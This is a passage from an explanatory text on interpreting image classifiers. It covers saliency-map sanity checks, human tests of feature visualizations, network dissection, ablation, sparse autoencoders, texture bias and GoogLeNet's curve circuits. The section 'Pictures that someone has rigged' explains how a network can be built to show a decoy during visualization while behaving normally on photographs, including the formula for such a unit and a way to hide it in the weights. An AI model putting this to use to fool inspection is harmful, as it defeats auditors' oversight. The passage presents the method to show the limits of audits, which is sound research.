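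Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to build a better network. In AlexNet's first layer, they found filters with very coarse and very fine patterns but few in between, and some with hardly any pattern. Their pictures of the second layer had jagged artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's large stride, the step between the positions where a filter is applied. AlexNet's 11 × 11 filters had a stride of 4 pixels, which sampled fine detail too sparsely. They cut the filters to 7 × 7 and the stride to 2, and the artefacts disappeared. The share of images for which a single network's five best guesses missed the correct label fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

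This is among the clearest practical gains from looking inside a network in those years, though the figure probably overstates what the pictures contributed. The new network also had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet split them between two graphics cards, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes. Half of the diagnosis came from first-layer weights, which can be viewed without a deconvnet. Jagged artefacts are a sign that the network is losing information early on, and an engineer can fix that without knowing what any deep unit computes.

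### Do the pictures depend on the weights?

If a picture shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the picture. For several years, hardly anyone checked whether it did.

The check mainly concerns methods that work backwards from a photograph. The simplest of these uses only slopes. For a given photograph, the slopes ∂S_c/∂I are the combined pixel weights from the previous section, which apply while a particular set of filters is active. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the size of each slope as brightness and called the result a saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the class score a lot. They used these maps to outline objects and found the right location within five guesses for 53.6% of the images in a 2013 competition, although the network had learned only from labels. The winner, which had learned from marked locations, reached 70.1%.

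Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet differs from the slope calculation only at the ReLUs. The slope calculation passes a value down through a unit if the unit was active on the way up, whatever the value's sign. The deconvnet instead passes down every positive value, even if the unit was inactive. A later method, guided backpropagation, passes a value down only if it is positive and the unit was active, and produces the sharpest pictures of the three.

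In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several such methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps each time. The plain slopes changed as soon as the top layers became random, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same crisp outline of a bird even when every weight was random. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. A network trained this way cannot learn what makes a digit a 0, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training.

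How can random weights produce a clear picture? Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked this out for a small convolutional network. Take an image patch y and many filters w with random weights, and average only the filters that y activates, those with w·y > 0. In every direction at right angles to y, positive and negative values cancel. Along y itself they cannot cancel, because every active filter has a positive component there. If the weights come from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation c, each filter contributes on average

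E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The result is a copy of the patch. Doing this at every position rebuilds the photograph.

The plain slopes avoid this because they also multiply each filter by the weight above it, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so the copies no longer cancel. The deconvnet discards them too but doesn't take into account which filters were active, so in the simplest random network it gives noise. With max-pooling, the photograph reappears, because the largest activation in a neighbourhood is nearly always above zero and the recorded switches therefore indicate which filters were active. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in experiments, including one with VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, filled with random weights.

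The deconvnet pictures are therefore partly copies of the photograph, but they also depend on the trained weights. In the random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the photograph in full detail. In the trained one, only some patches survived, because the trained filters do not respond to the others. The surviving patches were almost the same whichever class the researchers traced back from. When they altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", the plain saliency map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet pictures hardly changed.

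This undermines the layer-by-layer account less than it may seem, because that account rests mostly on which photographs excite each unit. Those are found by running the trained network forwards. If the nine strongest photographs for a layer-4 unit all contain dogs' faces, random weights in the backward calculation cannot explain it. The grey-square experiment does not depend on the deconvnet either. However, the fine detail in the reconstructions becomes doubtful. A sharply drawn eye may be there because the photograph had an eye, and not because the unit responds to eyes. Adebayo and colleagues note that Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found that some backward methods give similar pictures for different units.

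Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a randomization test because of the choice of task. In a standard digit image, the digit is the only object, so a correct map and an uninformed one both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld made tasks in which the two maps would differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso counted towards the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs in a random network but only the espresso in a trained one, so its maps can depend on the weights. This is only a partial defense of the method, because someone who uses it on an ordinary photograph usually doesn't know whether the map depends on the weights in that case. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, because both methods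 they tried pass the modified version.

Alexander Binder and colleagues raised a different criticism of the test in 2023, showing that uninformative maps can score well on it. A method's maps can change with the weights and still explain nothing, so passing is at best a minimum requirement. Researchers still use the test this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image network designed to be easier to interpret, includes layer-by-layer randomization among its checks and reports that the maps change considerably.

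Activation maximization is less prone to this problem because it usually starts from noise rather than a photograph. Any structure in the result must then come from the network or the regularization. It is harder to determine whether that structure shows how the unit behaves.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw examples of what excites a GoogLeNet unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The examples were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method or ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

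The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, which is good evidence that the pictures carry information about the units. But with photographs they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly exciting example instead of the full set, the scores were about 65% and 73%, respectively. Experts did no better than lay people. Using units that Olah and colleagues had picked for their clear pictures did not help much either, which counters the suspicion that published examples are unrepresentative.

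The contest arguably favored the example photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for everyday use, but less so for anyone worried about inputs unlike those in the collection, for which example photographs are no help. They also deliberately made the task easy by pairing photographs from opposite ends of the unit's activation range, so both figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

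Defenders of synthetic images had claimed, more specifically, that these images separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces, but an optimized image can show an eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a grey-brown square (the average colour of the pixels beneath it) over a different region. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more.

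The study tested 323 online workers and two of the researchers. People who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that a square covering the main object would reduce the unit's response more. Synthetic images raised this to 67% or 68%, while photographs, blurred photographs and mixtures of photographs and synthetic images gave 66% to 67%. Synthetic images therefore did not show their supposed advantage in revealing causes, and no kind of example helped much. The task is harder than the earlier one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but knowing what excites a unit evidently does little to help people predict the effect of a specific change.

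For *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel collected more than 130,000 human answers about 767 units in nine networks. They found that none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even those that were much larger or had been trained on far more images.

### Pictures that someone has rigged

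All these experiments used networks that nobody had tampered with. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that the builder of a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. Their method exploits the fact that the images in a gradient-ascent search look very unlike photographs, so a small additional circuit can learn to tell the two apart. Let s be 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, let f be the unit's original activation, and let d be the activation of a decoy unit that responds to some unrelated pattern. The rigged unit can then compute

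max(0, f − k(1 − s)) + max(0, d − ks)

where k is larger than f or d ever gets. On a photograph, the second term is zero and the unit outputs f, exactly as before. During a gradient-ascent search, the first term is zero, so the search climbs towards the decoy. The network's answers on photographs stay the same, and anyone who inspects the unit's synthetic picture sees the wrong thing.

Someone inspecting the weights might notice the extra circuit. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), Dilyara Bareeva and colleagues removed that clue by adjusting the existing weights instead of adding units. The adjustment changes the slopes around the usual starting images so that the search leads to a picture of their choice.

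Defenders of these pictures can fairly reply that nothing in gradient descent on photographs favors decoys, and that people could not have scored 82% with pictures unrelated to the units. However, Geirhos and colleagues found that in ordinary networks, synthetic images activate rather different units in the intermediate layers than photographs of the same class do. They also proved that the input that most excites a unit does not determine how the unit responds to other inputs, unless the unit is already known to compute something very simple. A picture is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by other means, as researchers later did with the GoogLeNet units that appeared to detect curves. For someone auditing another party's network, who can't assume that its builder was honest, a picture alone is weak evidence.

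A picture can correctly show one input that excites a unit and still leave out most of what the unit's weights and biases do. Gradient ascent can produce the same picture, a dark stripe on the left and a bright one on the right, for three different units: the edge filter with a bias of −1, the same filter with a bias of 0, and the second-layer unit that responds to edges in either direction. The first unit ignores faint edges, but the second does not. Only the third responds to edges that go from bright to dark. To tell the units apart, someone would have to measure their activations on many other images or follow the weights that lead into them.

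## Measuring what units and layers represent

From 2013 on, researchers also ran large sets of labelled photographs through image networks to measure how well a layer's activations separate classes, how much of a unit's active region lies on a particular kind of object, such as a dog, and how far accuracy drops without a given unit. The results support much of the account that the pictures suggested, in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to textures, parts and objects. They also added to a dispute about whether single units are the right thing to study.

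### What each layer makes available

After training their network on ImageNet, Zeiler and Fergus froze layers 1 to 7 and tested them on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two smaller collections with roughly 100 and 256 kinds of object. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of one layer at a time, using 30 photographs per class for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256. The classifier only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class.

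| Activations from | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| Layer 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| Layer 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| Layer 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| Layer 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| Layer 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Training the whole network from scratch on the same Caltech-101 photographs gave only 46.5% accuracy, so the frozen layers must have learned a lot from ImageNet that also applied to Caltech-101.

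Higher layers don't contain more information about the photograph than lower ones, because each layer works only with the output of the layer below. But a weighted sum can extract more of the useful information from higher layers. For example, no weighted sum of pixels can detect a vertical edge regardless of which side is brighter, but a weighted sum of the activations of two opposite edge filters can. The table doesn't show that the network uses what the classifier finds, since the classifier is a separate program with its own weights.

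Zeiler and Fergus then retrained their copy of AlexNet from scratch with some layers removed. The complete network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 18.1% of images. Without layer 7 the figure was 18.4%, and without layers 6 and 7 it was 22.4%. Layers 6 and 7 hold about 54 million of AlexNet's 60 million parameters, yet removing them raised the error only about as much as removing layers 3 and 4 (22.1%), which hold about 1.5 million. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any particular layer. That seems right as a claim about architectures, but each smaller network learned new weights that could make up for the missing layers, so the experiment can't show what layer 3 did in the original network.

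Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how general trained layers are by moving them from one network to another. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers to classify B. If the combined network is as accurate as one trained only on B, the copied layers are general enough for both tasks.

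Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven reduced it more. In a control meant to help interpret this drop, the copied layers came from the B network itself. Freezing the first three to six layers still reduced accuracy, most of all with four or five, even though those layers had already worked well for exactly this task. Gradient descent could not find new upper layers that worked as well with the frozen ones as the original upper layers had.

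Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation, meaning that units in neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training in a way that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. Co-adaptation explained most of the drop in the middle of the network, while in layers 6 and 7 the main cause was that the features were specific to the first task. Co-adaptation makes it harder to describe a network one layer at a time, because a middle layer's usefulness depends partly on how it fits with the next one.

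The more the two tasks differed, the less the upper layers transferred. Accuracy dropped 8% by the last copied layer when the halves were random, but 25% when one half had only man-made things and the other only natural ones. Even that was better than freezing layers with random weights, where accuracy fell to near chance once three layers were random. When the copied layers kept learning, the network was on average 1.6% more accurate than one trained only on the second task, so the first task still had some effect after 450,000 further training steps.

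### What single units detect

Scene recognition is a good test of whether units learn to detect objects, because the training labels name scenes, such as "bedroom", and not the objects in them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they showed crowd workers the parts of 60 photographs that activated it most strongly. The workers named what the parts had in common, marked those that did not fit, and had to reject three images that did not belong. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the images.

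In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units per object correlated only moderately (0.54) with how often the object appears in scenes, but more strongly (0.84) with the number of scene categories for which it is the best clue. This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because they helped it classify scenes. In another test, they removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms while the network still classified them correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of cases.

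The other 115 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not say whether these units had learned nothing or represented scenes in some other way.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the workers with a formula. They put together a collection of images in which people had already labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. The unit's active region in an image is wherever it exceeds that level. The score for a unit and a concept is

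IoU = (area in both the active region and the concept) / (area in at least one of them)

with both areas added up over the images. IoU stands for intersection over union.

Suppose there is a single image of 100 squares. A dog covers 20 squares, and the unit is active on 10, of which 6 are on the dog. Together the two regions cover 20 + 10 − 6 = 24 squares, so the unit's score for "dog" is 6/24 = 0.25.

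Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient in some ways, since a unit with only 2 of its 10 active squares on the dog in the example would still score 2/28, or 0.07. But a much higher cutoff would exclude good detectors of large things, because a unit's active region covers only 0.5% of the collection. If sky covers 10% of the collection, a unit active only on sky scores at most 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. Other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

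In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively, because the collection had few names for simple patterns. More generally, a unit that reliably detects something nobody labelled gets a low score.

The counts match the earlier pictures. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, and most detectors of objects and parts were in the fifth. Networks with more layers generally had detectors for more concepts. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by colouring grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

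The interpretability of a network's units turned out to be largely separate from its accuracy. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, raised accuracy on scenes from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors but slightly lowered accuracy.

### Do interpretable units matter more?

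A unit can detect dogs without having much influence on whether the network answers "dog". Researchers usually test a unit's influence by ablation, which means setting its output to zero for every input and measuring how much worse the network does.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this preference with

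selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the others. A unit with a mean of 3 on leopards and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only on leopards has a selectivity of 1.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a digit network, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units, or through optimized pictures of single units, might be misleading.

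This is a good reason to be cautious about class selectivity, but it doesn't show that interpretable units are unimportant. An edge filter in the first layer responds to photographs of nearly every class, so its class selectivity is low, yet it is easy to interpret and later layers depend on it. Nearly all of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features.

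They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a few. If removing one unit cut accuracy by 30 percentage points for three classes out of 1,000, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.09 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit hardly changes overall accuracy but significantly lowers accuracy on some classes. This suggests that single units are at least partly specialized, and that average accuracy is a poor way to detect it.

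Networks that memorised their training data were more sensitive to ablation than networks that generalised. When Morcos and colleagues removed units, networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that generalised worst also lost accuracy faster than the five that generalised best.

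### Units or directions?

These studies all assume that a unit is a natural thing to measure. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a random direction, meaning a randomly weighted combination of all the units in a layer, and found the images for which that combination was largest. In a digit network, the images for one random direction shared features such as a round stroke at the top, just as the images for a single unit did. In AlexNet, the images for random directions also looked as closely related as those for units. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

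If they were right, rotating a layer should make no difference to how many concepts its units detect. To see what a rotation does, take two units, one active on dogs with activation a and one active on lamps with activation b. A rotation by 45° replaces their activations with

r₁ = (a + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − a)/√2

The next layer can recover a as (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and b as (r₁ + r₂)/√2, so with suitable changes to that layer's weights, the network gives exactly the same answers as before. But r₁ is high for both dogs and lamps, so it matches neither label as well as the original units did.

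Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to all 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The network's individual units therefore matched more concepts than random directions did. One possible reason is that the cut-off at zero applies to each unit separately, so the network does not treat all directions alike, and training may align concepts with individual units as a result.

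I think the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Szegedy and colleagues judged their images by eye, and people easily find a common theme in a handful of images. A random direction also gives some units large weights, so its top images will probably excite several of those units at once and look alike for that reason. The overlap score is much stricter, because the response has to follow one labelled concept across the whole image collection. Units scored clearly higher than random directions on this measure, but that result doesn't show whether carefully chosen directions would score higher than units.

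### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic units, such as the one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars, are the main reason to look for better directions. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them directions that are not at right angles to each other (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

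Here is how two units can hold three features. Allow negative activations for simplicity, and give each feature a direction 120° from the others:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- lamp: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later unit can detect cars by using the car direction as its weights. If only a car is present, its weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. For a cat or lamp alone, the sum is −0.5, which the cut-off turns into zero. Two units can therefore represent three features without error if only one feature is present at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the cat and car detectors both give 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also makes the original units hard to interpret, because the first changes with all three features and the second rises for cars and falls for lamps.

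A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites the activations x of a layer as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each z, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually more features than units. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ is a penalty that keeps most of the z at zero for any one input. Olshausen and Field's program found edge filters in photographs on much the same principle, with pixels in place of activations.

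In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to five early layers of GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found units there that detect curves at different angles, but had found none for some angles. Using the autoencoder, Gorton found features for several of the missing angles. The autoencoder also split a unit that responds to curves at two very different angles into two features that each responded to one of the angles and a third that still responded to both. As Gorton raised the penalty λ, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a flaw in the autoencoder rather than something the network represents.

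These are good examples of features that nobody could have found by looking at units one at a time, but Gorton did not try to show systematically that they are typical. Gorton also trained some autoencoders on only one branch of a layer, and later found that many features are spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of features spread across layers.

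The old argument about units has changed now that researchers also study directions and autoencoder features. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any single number that depends on the input, which includes neurons, channels, directions and autoencoder features. Under this definition, the important question is which of these numbers can be used to describe the network reliably.

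### Do the new features hold up?

Ideally, two autoencoders with different random starting weights would find the same features. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found that they often find substantially different ones. The size of the difference depends on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across random starts at the sparsest setting, after training on a billion tokens (the small pieces into which a network divides its input). Almost no features were stable at the least sparse setting.

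Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions, while each unstable one had little effect. Groups of unstable features also reflected structure that recurred across autoencoders. For example, two autoencoders may represent something in the same plane but use different axes, which is the rotation problem in a smaller space.

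Attempts to make the features more stable need careful controls. The archetypal autoencoder seemed to give much more consistent results, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this largely to every run starting with the same directions.

Two features can have the same direction and still be active on different parts of an image. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) therefore compared their effects on the network's output. Li used the image networks DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learned from images with text. Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer, recorded how the output changed, and repeated this with the best-matching feature from a second autoencoder. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

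In the sixth layer of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed. In the eleventh layer of SigLIP, 41% did, and in the eleventh layer of DINOv2, with half as many features, 70% did. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so even 12% is far more than chance. Still, removing a feature to change a network's behaviour may have a different effect if the feature comes from another, equally good autoencoder. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images. More data might help, since *Neighbor Crowding* found that stability generally rises with training at the sparser settings.

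A feature that recurs may still not represent what its label suggests. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. A feature that represents striped bellies should switch on when the belly changes from plain to striped. Autoencoders with more features matched human labels better, but their features tended to respond less reliably to these changes. The existing scores that Klotz and colleagues tested also couldn't reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one, much as some saliency maps had looked the same for trained and random networks.

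Chiaburu and colleagues found that common measures of how interpretable these features are do not correlate with one another or with a score that they had checked against human judgments. That score is based on how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from a description. Sparse autoencoders clearly find some features that are hard to see in individual units, but so far there is little reason to think that any one autoencoder gives the correct list.

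### Shape or texture?

Measurements of layers and units seemed to confirm that networks recognize objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects, as LeCun and colleagues had described in 2015. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this account with images in which shape and texture disagree. A program repainted a photograph of one object with the texture of another, producing, for instance, a cat with elephant skin. The team showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four networks that had correctly classified all of the original photographs.

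When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly went by texture:

| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

A unit that responds only to fur can still get a good overlap score for "dog", because fur covers most of a dog. The photographs that activate it most will also show dogs. Neither overlap scores nor these photographs separate an object's outline from its surface, because the two nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs. The early studies were right that later layers respond to objects, but they did not establish that the networks recognise those objects by assembling their parts.

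A network can classify many ImageNet photographs without learning much about shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network whose units each received input from only a 9 × 9 pixel patch, far too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. On these images, the same kind of network reached only 10.0%. But a standard ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, up from 22% when trained on the originals. The preference for texture therefore came mainly from the training images rather than the architecture. Training on both versions and then fine-tuning on the originals raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 76.7%.

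Some later models come much closer to people on this test. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that ViT-22B, an image network with 22 billion parameters, chose shape 87% of the time. The same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier, and it chose shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do.

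## Reading an algorithm from the weights of an image classifier

Example photographs, optimized pictures and overlap scores describe what a unit responds to, but not how the weights produce that response. Between 2018 and 2021, Chris Olah and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI tried to explain this for GoogLeNet, which has about 10,000 units. GoogLeNet's five highest-scoring labels include the correct one for 89.5% of ImageNet photographs, according to *Summit* (2019).

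The group named the project Circuits, after its term for a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

- features are the basic elements of a network, and each corresponds to a direction in a layer, often a single unit;
- weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand;
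- similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks (the group calls this universality).

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its claims as speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third was, in the paper's words, "horribly wrong".

Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) divides the work into two steps, first understanding the units and then the weights between them. Because weights between deep units can't be interpreted on their own, an error in the first step carries over into the second. If a supposed curve detector responds to clocks instead, any account of how the network uses it to detect curves will also be wrong.

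### Ten units that respond to curves

The group studied ten units in GoogLeNet's fifth layer, mixed3b, more closely than any others. Each seemed to respond to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curves were convenient to study because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and because a program can draw any number of them.

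Optimized pictures for these units always showed curves, even when the optimization also rewarded variety. But the photographs that activated one of the units most strongly included many clocks. To find out why, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the layer below contributed to its activation. This calculation is exact for a single layer, because a unit's total before the cut-off at zero is its bias plus the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The contributions came from the curves in the photographs, so the unit was not simply a clock detector.

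Nick Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, as curve, imperfect curve, curve at the wrong orientation, or no curve. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always had a curve at the right orientation. However, the unit is active at only about 11% of positions, usually weakly, and Cammarata saw no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the unit's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That is plausible, since tracing the contributions revealed faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had labelled as having none, but the unit could still have a minor second role.

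The group also rotated photographs that excited one of the units. As that unit's activation fell, the next unit in the family became more active, so together the ten units cover most orientations. Gorton later filled several of the gaps with autoencoder features.

Drawn curves activated the units by up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and the curves' colour and brightness made little difference. The units do detect curves, but not very robustly, since some barely visible changes in angle or radius shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

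### The weights behind a curve detector

The main inputs to these ten units are line detectors and less precise curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. If both units respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the curve, and the weights around them are small and negative or zero. If they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

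Here is a simplified version for a unit that detects arches (∩). These are its weights on an earlier arch detector:

```
 0  1  1  1  0
 1  0  0  0  1
 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0
```

The later unit's weights on an earlier bowl (∪) detector are its weights on the earlier arch detector with the signs flipped, and its bias is −2. If an arch activates the arch detector to 1 and the bowl detector to 0.3 at each of the five positions, the later unit outputs 5 × (1 − 0.3) − 2 = 1.5.

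The negative weights keep the later unit from responding to other shapes. If a straight line gives both earlier detectors an activation of 0.5, the two cancel and the unit's total is −2. Without the negative weights, the total would be 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the unit would respond to the line. A very bright bowl might give the earlier arch detector an activation of 0.6 and the bowl detector 2. The total is then −9, but without the negative weights it would be 1. A lower bias could prevent these mistakes, but it would also make the unit miss faint arches. GoogLeNet's earlier curve detectors respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, but the ten later ones do not.

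The grids rotate with the orientation of the curve, a pattern the group calls equivariance. Explaining one curve detector therefore largely explains the other nine.

If this explanation is right, researchers should be able to build curve detectors without any training. Olah reports that a small Python program did this by setting the weights of hundreds of units across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial curve detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and found that their activations were approximately the same across a range of radii and orientations.

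This is stronger evidence than a convincing description of the weights, because a program has to specify a number for every connection. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves in roughly the way GoogLeNet does, but the learned weights may do other things as well. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation, though they couldn't explain many smaller weights. They also don't know why the learned units respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. They have suggested several reasons, such as wheel spokes and clock markings, but haven't settled on one.

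### Fine texture beside coarse texture

People expected vision networks to detect curves, so this case alone doesn't show that the method would work for features nobody had thought of. A better test is a family of fifteen units in the fourth layer, mixed3a, that the group had not expected to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how each responds to fine texture on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. This contrast often marks the edge of an object, but the units also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen.

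A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. The layer below might already have units that respond to a change of texture at a particular angle, which the detector then combines. Or the layer below might have separate units for fine and coarse texture, none of them sensitive to angle, and the weights might place the two kinds on opposite sides. Both versions could respond the same way to photographs, so the group looked at the weights.

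They approximated each detector's weights as

W(p, i) ≈ a(p)·f(i) + b(p)·c(i)

where W(p, i) is the weight on earlier unit i at position p. The lists f and c give each earlier unit's share in two groups. They contain no negative numbers, and all the detectors in the analysis share them. The grids a and b can be positive or negative and differ from one detector to another. This is a form of non-negative matrix factorization, a standard way to summarise a large table with a few patterns.

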